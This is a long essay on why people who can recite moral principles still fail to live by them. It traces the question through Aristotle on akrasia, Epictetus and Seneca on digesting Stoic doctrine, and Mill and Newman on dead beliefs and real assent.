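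An actor whose character says that the theory of Forms leads to a regress is not asserting this himself, and he may know a lot of philosophy or none. Sarah Broadie, who thinks that akratic people can be fully aware that they are doing wrong, notes that actors feel their lines, much as an akratic person may feel real shame. Erginel answers that an actor can speak passionately about the Forms without any idea what they are. This is right about the Forms but less clearly so about a moral principle, because feeling is one of the marks of a conviction, although an actor's feelings usually end with the play.

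Suppose a man recites a creed every week that tells him to forgive his enemies, but he has not spoken to his brother for years. If he resembles the drunk, his lapse must be temporary, so he will have forgiven people in other quarrels and will regret this one when his anger cools. If he resembles the actor, he says the words because the service calls for them, and he might admit as much to a friend. More likely he resembles the beginner. He means what he says and understands every sentence, but he has never worked out what the creed requires of him when his brother telephones. Beginners are supposed to move on, but many people who memorise a creed in childhood never do, even after forty years of repetition have made them fluent and certain.

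The comparisons also conflict when applied to the akratic. He regains his knowledge afterwards, so he must have had it before, like the drunk and unlike the beginner. Richard Kraut suggests a way to combine the comparisons in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Alternate Readings of Aristotle on Akrasia*. People with what Aristotle calls practical wisdom are never akratic, because practical wisdom requires the virtues of character, which bring appetite and anger into agreement with reason. An ordinary person's grasp of what to do can lose its force because it was never much of an intellectual achievement. If so, the akratic resembles both the drunk and the beginner, because passion can suspend knowledge that he had only half absorbed.

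### The sweet thing

Aristotle then looks at what causes the act, using what scholars call the practical syllogism. A syllogism is an argument that draws a conclusion from premises. When the premises are theoretical, a person who puts them together affirms the conclusion. In a practical syllogism, a general premise and a particular premise together lead him to act. If everything sweet ought to be tasted, and this thing is sweet, then a man who is able to taste it, and whom nothing prevents, must do so at once. He need not say any of this to himself. The premises describe what he must have wanted or judged, and what he must have noticed, for the act to occur. A maxim can't move anyone by itself, because every act concerns some particular thing that the person has to recognise.

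In the akratic man, Aristotle finds four things:

- a general opinion that forbids him to taste;
- an opinion that everything sweet is pleasant;
- an awareness that this thing is sweet, which is active;
- an appetite, which happens to be present.

Aristotle doesn't give the wording of the prohibition, but Erginel suggests something like "All sweet things are bad for health". Together with "this is sweet", it implies that the man should leave the thing alone. But "this is sweet" also combines with the opinion that sweet things are pleasant, and appetite, which can move the parts of the body by itself, leads him to eat.

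The man's opinions don't contradict each other, because something can be both pleasant and unhealthy. Aristotle says only the appetite is contrary to the rule. Socrates could therefore question the man at length and find no inconsistency in his beliefs. For a similar reason, animals can't be akratic. They have appetites and memories of particular things but no general judgement to act against.

Aristotle adds that the man under passion either lacks the last premise, which concerns something perceived and determines what people do, or has it only as the drunk has his Empedocles. Aristotle thus concedes to Socrates that passion does not drag knowledge in the full sense about like a slave, since that kind of knowledge is general. Passion affects only what the man perceives about the thing in front of him. He believes the maxim throughout, which helps explain why he can still recite it.

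Aristotle has just said that the man's awareness that this is sweet is active, but now he seems to say that the man lacks this awareness or only says the words.

### What the akratic knows as he acts

On the traditional reading, the man does not realise at the time that he is doing wrong. He has the rule, but passion stops him from connecting it with the cake on his plate. Defenders of this reading rely on the claim that anyone who puts both premises together must act on them unless something prevents him. Since the man eats the cake, they argue, he can't have put the prohibition together with "this is sweet".

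Müller finds two faults in this. First, the feature that attracts a person is often the one that the rule forbids. Someone may want fried food because it is fried and have decided against it for the same reason, and it is mysterious how he could notice the frying for one purpose and miss it for the other. Second, if he didn't know that he was eating something forbidden, he would not be breaking his rule voluntarily, but Aristotle holds that he is.

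Much of the interpretation depends on two Greek words. Erginel argues that a man's own desires can "prevent" him from acting on a conclusion, because Aristotle uses the same verb in the next sentence for the opinion that forbids tasting. Müller, replying to an earlier version of this argument, says that Aristotle uses the verb's passive form only for obstacles outside a person's beliefs and desires. The word usually translated as "premise" can also mean "proposition". If it does here, the man may be well aware that the food is sweet but lack a proper grasp of the conclusion that he should not eat it.

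On the opposite reading, the akratic knows what he should do, but passion is stronger. Kraut explains how the text might allow this. When Aristotle denies that the akratic has knowledge in the strict sense, he may only mean that nobody counts as having practical knowledge unless he acts on it. Early in the *Ethics*, Aristotle writes that something in akratic people fights against reason, which suggests that reason is still active in them. He also says that they can scheme to get what they want, and Broadie argues that anyone collected enough to scheme must be aware of being in the wrong. Erginel objects that Broadie assumes what she needs to prove, since passion might cloud a man's grasp of one thing but not of others.

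Kraut thinks this reading is hard to defend because Aristotle says that after the episode the man's ignorance dissolves and he regains his knowledge, as a drunk or a sleeper does. If his ignorance consisted only in failing to act, he could not regain his knowledge later, because by then he has eaten the cake. He can regain only his full recognition that he should not have eaten it. Erginel adds that the Greek word for ignorance means a failure to grasp something in all 23 of its occurrences in the *Ethics*. The reading would also make the theory circular, because "he lacked knowledge" would only mean that he didn't act.

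Erginel takes a middle position based on Aristotle's distinction between weak and impetuous people. A weak man deliberates and concludes that he should refuse a slice of chocolate cake. When appetite takes over, he can still say this conclusion aloud, but he grasps it too poorly for it to stop him. An impetuous man never reaches the conclusion because he doesn't deliberate. On this account, a dieter's mind may be clear while he struggles over the cake, clouded while he eats it, and clear again when he regrets it. Erginel argues that the passages about inner struggle do not contradict this, since they describe what akratic people are like in general and never place the struggle during the act.

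If the father blurted out the lie, he was impetuous. If he rehearsed it in the lift and told it while still thinking it wrong, he was weak. But if he concluded there that lying was the best thing to do, he was not akratic, because he acted on his decision.

Müller thinks passion suspends a man's reasoning in general, not just his grasp of one conclusion. His evidence is that sleep, madness and drunkenness affect everything a person knows, and that Aristotle writes in *On the Soul* that emotion, disease or sleep sometimes covers over the mind. Müller still thinks the man keeps many of his abilities, which distinguishes this view from the traditional reading it resembles. The man can speak, understand what he is saying and draw on experience, as a cook can combine spices without deliberating. But he can no longer grasp the reason for his decision as a reason, so the decision no longer moves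 him, and he acts because the cake looks pleasant.

Müller also removes the apparent contradiction about "this is sweet". He takes the passage with the two opinions to describe the man just before he gives in, when he still has both the rule and the perception in view. The man never chooses to abandon his decision, because the change is bodily. Aristotle leaves it to the students of nature to explain how people recover from it.

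This solves the problem in the text better than the traditional reading does, but it makes the theory hard to test, because Müller can attribute anything clever the man does while eating the cake to experience. Müller suggests one possible check. A smoker gives in late at night, finds that he has run out of cigarettes, and has to work out where to get some. This deliberation may revive his decision not to smoke, and he may go to bed without a cigarette. If lapses never ended this way, that would count against Müller.

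An example from the Oxford philosopher J. L. Austin bears on whether Aristotle was right about people. Austin imagined taking two portions of ice cream at a college dinner where there was only one for each person. He might do it without snatching or losing control of himself, and he remarked that people often give in to temptation "with calm and even with finesse". Erginel thinks Aristotle can accept this, since the appetites Aristotle describes are not irresistible. But a diner who is calm, and who can explain why he shouldn't take the second portion, shows no sign of a clouded mind except that he takes it. Later regret wouldn't settle the matter, because people also regret things they did with a clear head.

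### How words become one's own

In Ross's translation, a science has to "become part of" the beginner who is learning it. The Greek verb means to grow together with something, and Aristotle thinks moral principles become part of people in a similar way, through long practice. People become just by doing just acts, as they become builders by building and lyre players by playing the lyre.

Aristotle says that people become just by doing just acts, yet it seems that a person would have to be just already to do them. He answers that someone can write a word correctly by luck or because a teacher tells him what to write, but he is literate only when he does it from his own knowledge. In the same way, a child who returns a borrowed toy because his mother tells him to does a just act, although he is not yet a just person. To act as a just person does, he must know what he is doing, choose it for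 its own sake, and act from a firm and settled character. Aristotle says that knowledge matters little compared with the other two conditions, which people meet only by doing just acts often.

Aristotle complains that most people don't perform virtuous acts but take refuge in talk, thinking that philosophy will make them good. He compares them to patients who listen carefully to the doctor and then do nothing he prescribes. Such patients could probably repeat the advice word for word. Elsewhere he compares the akratic man to a city that passes the right decrees and has good laws but doesn't use them, and the wicked man to a city that uses its laws, which are bad. The akratic man has at least accepted the right principles, while the patients are no further on than the beginner because they have never started the treatment.

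Aristotle treats what a person enjoys as the sign that practice has worked. A dinner guest who gladly refuses cake is temperate, while one who resents refusing it is self-controlled but not yet temperate. This fits poorly with the idea that people show conviction by what they give up, because refusing is harder for the self-controlled guest, and many people would admire him more for it. Still, the temperate guest is more likely to refuse at the next dinner, because he has no appetite to overcome.

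*Aristotle on Learning to Be Good* (1980), by Myles Burnyeat, is the best known modern account of this training. It starts from Aristotle's remark that a student of ethics needs good habits first. Aristotle explains that the fact is the starting point, and that a student who sees it plainly enough will not need the reason as well at the start. Burnyeat calls the fact "the that" and the reason "the because". A child may believe that sharing is noble because his parents say so, but Burnyeat thinks he has learned it only in a weak sense. He learns it in a stronger sense when he shares under their guidance and comes to enjoy it as something noble. Burnyeat compares this to learning that skiing is enjoyable. A person can take a friend's word for it, but he learns it for himself only by skiing until he enjoys it. The child learns the reasons later, and they explain something he already cares about.

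On Burnyeat's reading, trained feelings make a right opinion stable before a person learns the reasons for it. Laches, the general who stood firm in battle but couldn't define courage, fares better on this reading than he did in Plato, since he has the "that" (he knows that certain acts are noble) but lacks the "because" (why they are). On this reading, habituation also does more than produce automatic behaviour, such as always locking the door, because it teaches the child to see certain acts as noble.

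At the end of the *Ethics*, Aristotle applies this to his own lectures. If arguments could make people good, he says, those who supplied them would deserve large fees. Arguments can encourage young people who already love what is noble. But most people obey fear rather than shame, and have no idea of noble pleasures because they have never tasted them. Habit has to prepare the student's soul beforehand, as a farmer prepares soil for seed. For the same reason, he warns early on that young people, and older people who still follow their passions, get nothing from lectures on conduct.

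Aristotle therefore wants laws to regulate upbringing and to continue training people as adults. Sparta, he says, is almost the only city that has tried this. Elsewhere the work falls to parents, and he thinks a father's instructions and habits have particular force at home because his children love him. If so, the children at the breakfast table learn about honesty both from the maxim and from what they see their father do when the truth is inconvenient.

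A child learns to enjoy whatever the people around him treat as noble, and they may be wrong. Aristotle defended slavery, which was an ordinary part of life in the cities he knew, though he was as well placed as anyone to examine its justification. If good habits supply the starting points for moral reasoning, bad ones do too, and a person who enjoys his bad habits will be hard to argue with. Practice also may not lead to pleasure, since plenty of people practise the piano for years and hate it. And Aristotle never says how long a principle takes to become part of a person, so a defender can explain any lapse by saying that it had not yet done so. The sign he offers somewhat limits this excuse, because an observer can find out what someone enjoys before seeing how he acts under temptation.

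Aristotle's theory gives little hope to adults who had a bad upbringing. He thinks it is hard, if not impossible, to remove long-standing character traits by argument, and that even with every good influence people should perhaps be content with "some tincture of virtue". The Stoics, who taught grown men, expected more of them and gave them daily exercises.

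## Epictetus and Seneca: students who can repeat the doctrine

Epictetus, who lived from about 55 to 135, was a slave in Rome before he opened a school at Nicopolis, on the coast of Greece, where he taught Stoicism. The Stoics held that virtue is the only good and vice the only evil. They called everything else "indifferent", including wealth, health, pain and death, because it cannot make a person's life good or bad. Epictetus's students could explain this doctrine in detail, but he complained that they did not live by it. None of his own writing survives, but one of the students, Arrian, wrote the complaints down.

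### The family of Hector and the storm at sea

In one chapter of the *Discourses* (Matheson's translation, 1916), Epictetus begins by describing the Master argument, a puzzle about possibility made up of three propositions that can't all be true. He knows which philosophers gave up which proposition, but he admits that he has never examined the question and has no view on it. He says this makes him no better than a grammarian, a teacher of literature who can report that Priam was Hector's father and that Homer is the authority for it. He adds that a vain man could amaze a dinner party by listing everyone who had written on the argument, but would only become sillier and more tiresome.

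Repeating other people's views without testing them does little harm in literature, but Epictetus thinks people are even more prone to it when they talk about conduct. He imagines a student reciting that the virtues are good, the vices bad, and life, death, pleasure and pain indifferent. Asked how he knows, the student replies that Hellanicus says so in his history of Egypt. The answer is deliberately absurd, because Hellanicus was a chronicler. Epictetus says the student might as well cite him as Chrysippus, the greatest of the early Stoics, if he has never tested the doctrine and formed his own judgement.

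Epictetus then imagines the student on a ship in a storm. The sail cracks, the student cries out to heaven, and a bystander asks him whether shipwreck is a vice. The student reaches for a belaying pin to hit him. Next, Epictetus imagines that Caesar has summoned the student to answer a charge. As the student goes in, pale and trembling, someone asks whether Caesar can put vice into the people who come before him. The student answers that he already has enough troubles.

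Epictetus tells his students to watch their own conduct to find out which school they belong to. He predicts that most of them will turn out to be Epicureans, who believed that pleasure is the good, and that a few will be feeble followers of Aristotle. He adds that the people who use Stoic phrases can recite Epicurean ones just as well. If so, their fluency is no evidence of which doctrine they hold.

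The storm is a severe test, though. Epictetus asks to see someone who is happy while ill, in exile or dying, and says he has never seen one. A test that everyone fails can't show which students have absorbed more of the doctrine. Epictetus seems to realise this, because he says he would settle for a Stoic still in the making.

### Impression, assent and impulse

Plato and Aristotle could explain the student's panic by saying that something other than reason overpowered him. In Plato's *Republic*, Leontius is ashamed of wanting to look at corpses but looks anyway, because part of his soul pulls against his reason. The Stoics denied that an adult's soul has any such part.

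In the Stoic account, an action begins with an impression, which is how something appears to a person. A cake, for example, may appear worth eating. The person can assent to the impression, reject it or suspend judgement. If he assents, an impulse to act follows. Epictetus adds that nobody can help assenting to what seems true or going after what seems good. A man who eats the cake must therefore judge, as he eats it, that it is worth eating.

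Tremblay's *Akrasia in Epictetus* uses Brad Inwood's distinction between two senses of weakness of will to show what this theory allows. In the strict sense, a weak-willed person acts against a judgement he still holds. In the broader sense, he abandons an earlier decision or plan because he has forgotten it or changed his mind. The Stoics can accept only the broader kind, so the student on the ship can't be thinking that death is indifferent while he screams. This is close to what Socrates argued in the *Protagoras*, and it makes the student's good lecture the day before harder to understand.

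Epictetus speaks as a student who has assented to the philosophers' arguments and has never found stronger ones, yet feels no relief from fear and grief. If assent brings with it an impulse to act, his assent should have changed his behaviour. Epictetus suggests that the student may never have got rid of the opposite opinions, or may not have exercised the new ones, so that they are like armour that has rusted in storage and no longer fits him.

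The first suggestion implies that a reciter may also go wrong by having too many beliefs. The father who tells his children to be honest may fully believe that maxim, but he may also believe, without ever having said so, that an angry manager is a terrible thing.

### Hasty assent and weak assent

Tremblay (2021), in *Theory and Training in Epictetus' Program of Moral Education*, builds on these suggestions to explain how committed students fail. He finds two main faults in how they assent.

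One failing is haste. Epictetus observes that people use scales to judge weight and rulers to judge whether a thing is straight, rather than guessing. Yet in the one matter on which their happiness depends, they act on their impressions immediately, and he compares them to madmen. A hasty student has the standard he needs, which is whether the thing in question lies within his own choice, but he doesn't apply it. If he assents to something true, he is right by luck.

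Tremblay calls the other fault weakness. It comes from what the Stoics called passions, strong emotions such as fear and grief that arise when someone judges an indifferent thing to be good or bad. Chrysippus compared a passion to running. A walker can stop when he likes, but a runner's momentum carries him on. The Stoics thought the soul was a physical thing that shrinks from what it judges bad and swells towards what it judges good, so Tremblay takes the momentum almost literally. This would explain why, according to an ancient report, people can keep feeling a passion after someone has taught them that it is mistaken.

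A critic might reply that the Stoics have reintroduced the irrational part of the soul under another name, since the fear, while it lasts, resists reason just as Plato's appetites do. The Stoics can point out that the fear began with the person's own assent, so the cure is to correct his beliefs. They do differ from Plato on where the fear came from and how to treat it later, but that makes no difference to the student on the ship while he is afraid.

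Tremblay also blames the order in which students learn. Epictetus divides training into three areas: what to desire and avoid, how to act in one's roles as a citizen or a son, and how to make one's judgements secure. The third includes logic, and ambitious students like to begin there. But someone who is still afraid of death will fail in his duties whenever they become dangerous. Epictetus says that Socrates never even considered obeying when the Thirty Tyrants sent him to arrest Leon. Fear could not compel him, because he wanted to keep his honour, which only he could give up.

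### Digestion

Epictetus often compares his students' failure to absorb philosophy to a failure to digest food. Bread and wine kept in a storeroom are good only for showing to visitors, he says, but when a person consumes them they become muscle, blood and a good complexion. He tells people who want to lecture before they are ready that they have swallowed their principles raw and are about to vomit them up, and he tells one who offers to read out his commentaries to find someone else to vomit over.

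The image returns in the Handbook, or Encheiridion, Arrian's short summary of the lessons. Sheep digest their fodder and produce wool and milk, rather than bringing the fodder to the shepherd to show how much they have eaten. Students should likewise say little about their principles and let others see what they do. In the same chapter, which Dickinson College Commentaries' *Lead by Example* presents with notes, Epictetus tells the student at a dinner party to eat properly rather than talk about how one should eat. He praises Socrates for having so little vanity that he took people to meet philosophers when they asked him for an introduction.

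Epictetus speaks of digesting principles in only a few passages, and he never explains what this means in the mind. In *Digestion and Moral Progress in Epictetus*, Tremblay (2019) proposes that a student digests a principle by applying it to one particular thing after another until his beliefs about those things agree with it.

Epictetus thinks that everybody has some correct general ideas, such as that one should pursue what is good and avoid what is bad. People go wrong when they decide which things are good or bad. Stoic theory gives a student the principle that only virtue is good, but he still has to work out what follows in a particular case. Epictetus describes students who can lecture systematically on good and evil but are upset if someone in the audience laughs. They agree that other people's opinions are neither good nor bad, yet they also believe that this laughter is bad for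 them. To digest the principle, they would have to apply it to the laughter, then to a rude letter and a lost election, and so on until they made no exceptions.

So a student begins with a weak commitment to a general claim, and fear can easily overcome that commitment. Digestion gives him firm beliefs about particular things. Aristotle's beginner has a similar problem, since his science has not yet become part of him, but Tremblay is more specific about what the student still has to do.

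Tremblay argues that this needs training and not just longer study, because a student can't learn to resist haste and fear where nothing provokes them. Epictetus says theory is the easier part because nothing in the classroom opposes the right conclusion, whereas in life many things lead people away from it. He therefore has students practise bearing insults patiently and going without wine and sweet cakes. He also tells them to go out at daybreak and question themselves about everyone they meet. If they see a man grieving for his child, they should ask whether death lies within our choice. Since it doesn't, they should reject the impression that something bad has happened.

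A student can recite particular judgements as easily as general ones, so making a statement more specific doesn't turn it into a conviction. He could stand on the quay and sincerely declare that if this ship sinks today, his own drowning will be no evil. But he can't find out there whether he could make the same judgement when the impression that drowning is an evil is strong, and that is the test of conviction.

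In *Akrasia in Epictetus*, Tremblay describes weakness differently, as a student's refusal to accept what follows from his own principle. Suppose he has learned that all external events are indifferent, and then hears that his mother has died. He sees that her death must therefore be indifferent, but he can't believe it. Epictetus thinks that nobody can knowingly hold contradictory beliefs, so the student gives up the principle. Tremblay takes this to be what Epictetus means by vomiting, although the passages about lecturers seem to be mainly about showing off.

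Tremblay treats this as a failure of digestion, but the student may have learned something. He has tested a general claim against a case and found that he can't accept the result, which is often a good reason to reject a claim. Epictetus would say that false beliefs about death have corrupted the student's reaction, but the digestion metaphor already assumes that the doctrine is sound.

### What other scholars say about training

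John Sellars, who drew attention to the metaphor before Tremblay, says that digestion means absorbing philosophical ideas into one's character. He argues that Epictetus thought of living well as a craft. A shoemaker has to understand shoes and practise making them, and a philosopher likewise needs both theory and exercises. In John Cooper's view, by contrast, rational argument is enough to improve a person, and Epictetus attacks people who study for the wrong reasons, not study itself.

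Epictetus says that students should not be content with learning but should add practice and then training, which supports Sellars's view. But if Tremblay is right about digestion, this counts less against Cooper than it seems to, because a student who works out that a particular insult is indifferent is still reasoning, but about something more specific and personal.

Tad Brennan raises a harder problem. If all behaviour comes from beliefs, evidence and argument should be able to change it. Yet Epictetus tells students to repeat their principles day and night, which gives them no new reason to believe anything and looks more like taming an animal than persuading a person. Brennan suspects that the Stoics are treating the soul as if it had an irrational part after all. Tremblay replies that the exercises are rational because they help people form true beliefs in situations where they would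 otherwise form false ones. This is convincing for the exercise of stopping to question an impression, but less so for going without cake, since abstinence may simply weaken the appetite for it.

### What goes wrong on the ship

Suppose the student accepted before he sailed that death is indifferent. When the sail cracks, he has the impression that he is about to drown and that this is terrible. If he assents to it without first comparing it with what he said in class, his assent is hasty.

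But haste can't be the whole explanation, because the bystander reminds him of the doctrine. A student who had only forgotten it would calm down, or at least stop to think, but this one picks up a weapon. He must still believe, as he has since childhood, that his own drowning would be a disaster, and the fear this belief produces is already too strong for a question to stop. He has used the doctrine to talk about death in general and never applied it to himself. If he had digested it, he would have begun with smaller losses, judging each time that nothing bad had happened, and the judgement that drowning is no evil would have been of a familiar kind.

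Epictetus infers what people believe from what they do, so his theory risks the same circularity as Socrates'. An observer can avoid this by watching how students handle the smaller trials before the voyage. If students who did well in those trials panicked on the voyage as often as the others, that would be evidence against Epictetus's training.

An observer would also need to know which reactions to count. In his *Attic Nights*, the Roman author Aulus Gellius describes sailing through a violent storm with a well-known Stoic, who turned pale. When Gellius asked him about it afterward, the philosopher took out a volume of the *Discourses* that has since been lost. In it, Epictetus says that a sudden crash or danger can make even a wise man turn pale for a moment, before he has had time to judge. Unlike other people, the wise man doesn't go on to assent to the impression that something terrible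 is happening. His pallor is like the fear of visitors on a glass walkway who know that it will hold. So the student who trembles as he goes in to Caesar has not yet failed. His answer to the question about vice and his reaching for the belaying pin are better evidence against him.

### Aristo's argument that precepts are useless

The Stoics also argued about whether maxims do any good. The main record of the dispute is Seneca's Letter 94, *On the Value of Advice*. Seneca, a Roman statesman and Stoic who died when Epictetus was a child, wrote it to his friend Lucilius. The letter is about precepts, which are maxims for particular kinds of situation, such as how to treat one's wife or bring up one's children. Seneca contrasts them with doctrines, the general principles of philosophy.

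Aristo of Chios, an early Stoic, thought that philosophers should drop precepts altogether. He argued that someone who believes money is a great good will not follow advice about spending it wisely, just as a man with something blocking his eyes can't follow directions about where to walk. Someone who has understood that money is neither good nor bad doesn't need the advice, because he can work out for himself how to spend it.

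Aristo also argues that nobody needs to hear an obvious precept, while a doubtful one has to be proved, and the proof then makes the precept unnecessary. Precepts would also have to be endless, since advice for a man who marries a widow differs from advice for a man who marries a rich woman. A javelin thrower who trains on one target can then hit any other, and in the same way a person who has learned how to live has learned how to live with his wife. Aristo adds that the people who give the most advice can't follow it, like the schoolmaster with the worst temper who tells boys never to lose theirs.

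Seneca answers that people can know something without attending to it. A man may know that it is wrong to demand faithfulness from his wife while he pursues other men's wives, and still do it. Advice makes him look at what he already knows, which he may have been trying not to do. This is Seneca's best reply, because it shows that Aristo has left out the man who knows something but isn't thinking about it, and whom a reminder might help.

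Seneca also denies that everything follows from the doctrine. Curing a man of greed doesn't teach him how to use money. Similarly, an eye doctor who has removed an obstruction still tells the patient to start in the dark and get used to daylight gradually. This seems right about money, where good intentions can't replace experience, though Aristo could say that accountants, not philosophers, should give such advice.

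Seneca's claim that precepts can work without proof is more doubtful. He says that people accept a lawyer's opinion without hearing the reasons, and that proverbs such as "Fortune favours the brave" go straight to the emotions and stir the seeds of virtue in the soul. The lawyer is a fair example, since it can be sensible to trust an expert, but a proverb can stir people even if it is false. Another line he quotes, roughly that the way to cure trouble is to forget it, would be bad advice for someone in debt.

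Aristo could also object that a man who knows his duty and ignores it has not properly learned the doctrine, since Aristo's claim was about someone who had thoroughly absorbed it. That makes the claim harder to refute but less useful. If absorbing a doctrine includes being able to apply it under pressure, hardly anyone has absorbed one, and Aristo hasn't said how they could. Reminders and exercises might be part of how people do it.

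In Letter 94, Seneca concedes that precepts can't overthrow false beliefs by themselves and help only alongside other treatment. Cleanthes, the second head of the Stoic school, had called them useful but feeble unless they derive from doctrine. (Researchers have since tried a version of this comparison on language models, training them on rules with and without explanations.) In Letter 95, Seneca argues that someone who has only precepts may do the right thing without knowing that it is right. A precept to visit the sick, for example, doesn't supply the right reason for going. People approve of a man who sits at a sick friend's bedside until they learn that he is hoping for a legacy, and Seneca compares such a man to a vulture waiting for a corpse.

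### Remembering and knowing

Lucilius liked maxims and asked for more, but in Letter 33 (*Seneca's Moral Epistles 1-65*) Seneca refuses to send him a collection. He writes that children can learn sayings by heart because their minds can't yet hold anything larger, but a grown man should be ashamed to lean on them. Such a man can report what Zeno or Cleanthes said, but Seneca wants to know what he says himself. Seneca distinguishes remembering something, which is looking after what someone else has entrusted to you, from knowing it, which is making it your own so that you no longer look back at the teacher. Epictetus makes the same complaint about students who talk like grammarians.

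In Letter 84, which Tremblay quotes, Seneca explains how a reader can make other people's thoughts his own. He compares readers to bees, which gather from many flowers and turn what they collect into honey. He also compares reading to food, which is a burden while it lies whole in the stomach and gives strength only once it has changed. He says readers must digest what they read, or it will enter their memory without becoming part of the mind's own ability. To do this, he recommends writing about what one has read. Elsewhere he advises Lucilius to choose one thought a day to digest.

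Seneca's digestion differs from the kind Tremblay finds in Epictetus. A man who combines his reading into an original essay has made something of his own, as the bees do, but writing it may not change his behaviour. Epictetus warned students against this when he told them not to boast about how well they could compose dialogues. Originality shows that a person is not merely repeating someone else's words, but people often also take it as a sign that he means what he says.

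### Learning maxims by heart

Epictetus requires a surprising amount of recitation, given how much he scorns it. He tells students to keep certain thoughts at hand night and day, to write them down, read them, and talk about them to themselves and others. They should not go to sleep, get up, eat or drink without them. The Greek title of Arrian's Handbook means something held in the hand, and its 53 short chapters suit a reader who wants to carry the main points with him. Epictetus's own teacher, Musonius Rufus, said he had overcome his fear of exile by constantly repeating the arguments that exile is no evil. The emperor Marcus Aurelius wrote his *Meditations* for himself and filled it with reminders of things he had long believed.

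One purpose of repetition is to bring principles to mind quickly. An impression arrives quickly, and a person judges it by whatever beliefs come to mind. Rodrigo Braicovich, who has written on repetition in Epictetus, argues that examining an impression means confronting it with opinions one already holds. If so, it matters which opinions come to mind first. A student who hasn't thought about a principle for a month will probably remember it only after he has shouted at someone. Repetition can help him remember it sooner without giving him any new reason to believe it, which partly answers Brennan. Brennan himself admits that children learn multiplication by rote and that nobody thinks arithmetic is less rational for it.

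Repetition helps the hasty student most, because he only needs to remember his principle in time. It helps the weak student less, since the reminder from the bystander on the ship makes matters worse. A false maxim, if repeated often enough, also comes to mind as quickly and feels as familiar as a true one.

Having a maxim ready does not show that a student has digested it. Epictetus says that the bread in the storeroom is also ready at hand for display, and he uses nearly the same Greek expression for the thoughts he wants his students to keep by them. A lecturer recites maxims to an audience he hopes to impress, while Epictetus wants the student to say them to himself when something frightens or tempts him, beginning by asking the impression to "wait a while for me". The words may be identical, so someone who overheard the two practising in their rooms could not tell them apart.

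Practice in a room also has to rely on imagination. A student who has never been in a storm could rehearse every evening what he would tell himself in a shipwreck, and he might learn to say it quickly and sincerely.

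## Words without experience: Mill's Christians and Cheng Yi's farmer

Epictetus's student could say that drowning is no evil, but he had never come close to drowning, and the words may have meant little to him until the sail cracked. The English philosopher John Stuart Mill thought most of the Christians he knew recited their creed in a similar way because nobody around them disputed it. His contemporary John Henry Newman thought people needed an experience more than an argument. About eight centuries earlier, the Chinese philosopher Cheng Yi had made a similar point with the example of a farmer who had met a tiger.

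### Dead beliefs

Mill discusses these Christians in the second chapter of *On Liberty* (1859), which argues that neither governments nor public opinion should silence anyone. If the silenced opinion is true, everyone else loses the chance to learn it. But Mill thinks they lose something even if it is false, because they no longer have to defend the true opinion they already hold. First they forget the reasons for it. Eventually they forget what it means, and keep only "a few phrases retained by rote".

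Mill's example is the sayings of the New Testament. All Christians believe that the poor are blessed, that they should love their neighbours as themselves, and that a man should give his coat to someone who takes his cloak. Yet Mill says that hardly one Christian in a thousand tests his conduct by these sayings. The rest, he says, follow the custom of their nation, class or religious group. They give to the poor because people in their position do, and they look to Mr. A and Mr. B to see how far to go in obeying Christ.

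Mill writes that these people sincerely believe the sayings, as people believe anything they have always heard praised and never heard discussed. But they believe them "just up to the point to which it is usual to act upon them". This could also explain the father who praises honesty at breakfast and lies to his manager. He may sincerely believe that people should always tell the truth, but only as far as is usual in his office, where everyone says their report is nearly finished whether or not it is.

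Mill calls a belief dead when the believer has never realised it in "the imagination, the feelings, or the understanding". Someone with a dead belief about the poor doesn't picture any poor person when he hears a saying about them, feels only a habitual respect for its sound, and has not worked out what he would have to do to follow it. Mill says people still use such doctrines against their opponents and cite them as reasons for whatever they already do and approve of. A dead belief can also prevent a living one from forming, since someone who assumes he already has a view about the poor sees no need to develop one.

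Mill's explanation is that people struggling to establish a creed know what they are fighting for and how it differs from other creeds, but once it has won or stopped spreading, their descendants inherit it and stop listening to objections. He contrasts the Christians of his day with the early ones, whose enemies remarked on how they loved one another. He also observes that the beliefs most active in strict Christians of his time came from Calvin or Knox. He thinks this is partly because members of a sect have to defend its special doctrines against outsiders.

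The comparison with the early Christians may have another explanation. Joining a persecuted sect was dangerous, so the sect probably attracted people who already cared a great deal, whereas a child born into an established church belongs to it whether or not he cares. Mill's claim about custom is easier to check. If he is right, a man who moves to a different class or office should change his conduct but keep his creed. Something similar happens to the soul in Plato's story of Er after it leaves its well-ordered city.

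A Christian could also reply that he has interpreted the sayings rather than forgotten them. A father of four who literally took no thought for the morrow would neglect his children. This is a good defence if the Christian can say how much thought is allowed without first looking at what Mr. A does.

### Argument as a remedy

Mill's remedy is argument with people who disagree. He thinks ninety-nine in a hundred educated men, including fluent debaters, have never put themselves in the position of those who think differently. They need to hear opposing arguments from people who believe them and defend them as strongly as they can, not only from their own teachers, who also supply the refutations.

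Mill considers the objection that students of geometry understand the theorems without hearing anyone deny them. He answers that geometry has no opposing arguments to hear, whereas in morals and politics three-quarters of the case for any disputed opinion consists in explaining away whatever seems to favour its rivals.

Mill counts it as progress when people come to agree on a truth, but he would like teachers to find some substitute for a real opponent. He praises Socrates for showing people who had merely adopted common opinions that they attached no definite meaning to those opinions.

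In the same chapter, however, Mill observes something that counts against his remedy. Everyone repeats general remarks about life, but most people first learn what they mean through experience, usually painful. After some misfortune, a man remembers a proverb he has known since childhood and realises that it would have saved him if he had felt its meaning earlier. Mill admits that nobody can fully understand some truths without such experience, but he says the man would have understood much more if he had often heard people who understood the proverb argue for and against it.

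Suppose the proverb was about lending money to friends. Debate could have taught the man which loans tend to go wrong and why, so he might have recognised the danger when his own friend asked for one. It is less clear whether debate would have made him feel the danger.

Argument also keeps alive only the beliefs people argue about. Hardly anyone argues against loving one's neighbour, and Mill's strict believers had to defend their sect but still cared more about Calvin's doctrines than about the sayings of Christ. Mill remarks that people use dead doctrines against their opponents, which suggests that a person can argue for years without reviving a belief. His remedy seems likely to help people understand their beliefs, but he gives little reason to expect that it will reach the imagination or the feelings.

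### Notional and real assent

In *Notional and Real Assent*, a chapter of his *Grammar of Assent* (1870), the Catholic priest John Henry Newman distinguishes two ways of accepting the same statement as true. A person giving notional assent thinks of abstractions, while a person giving real assent thinks of particular things he has experienced or can vividly imagine.

The philosopher H. H. Price explains in *Newman's Distinction between Real and Notional Assent*, a lecture from almost a century later, that "real" here comes from the Latin *res*, a thing. Notional assent can therefore be perfectly sincere. In Price's example, every schoolboy agrees that the United States is a very large country, but someone who spends three and a half days crossing it by train agrees in a new way.

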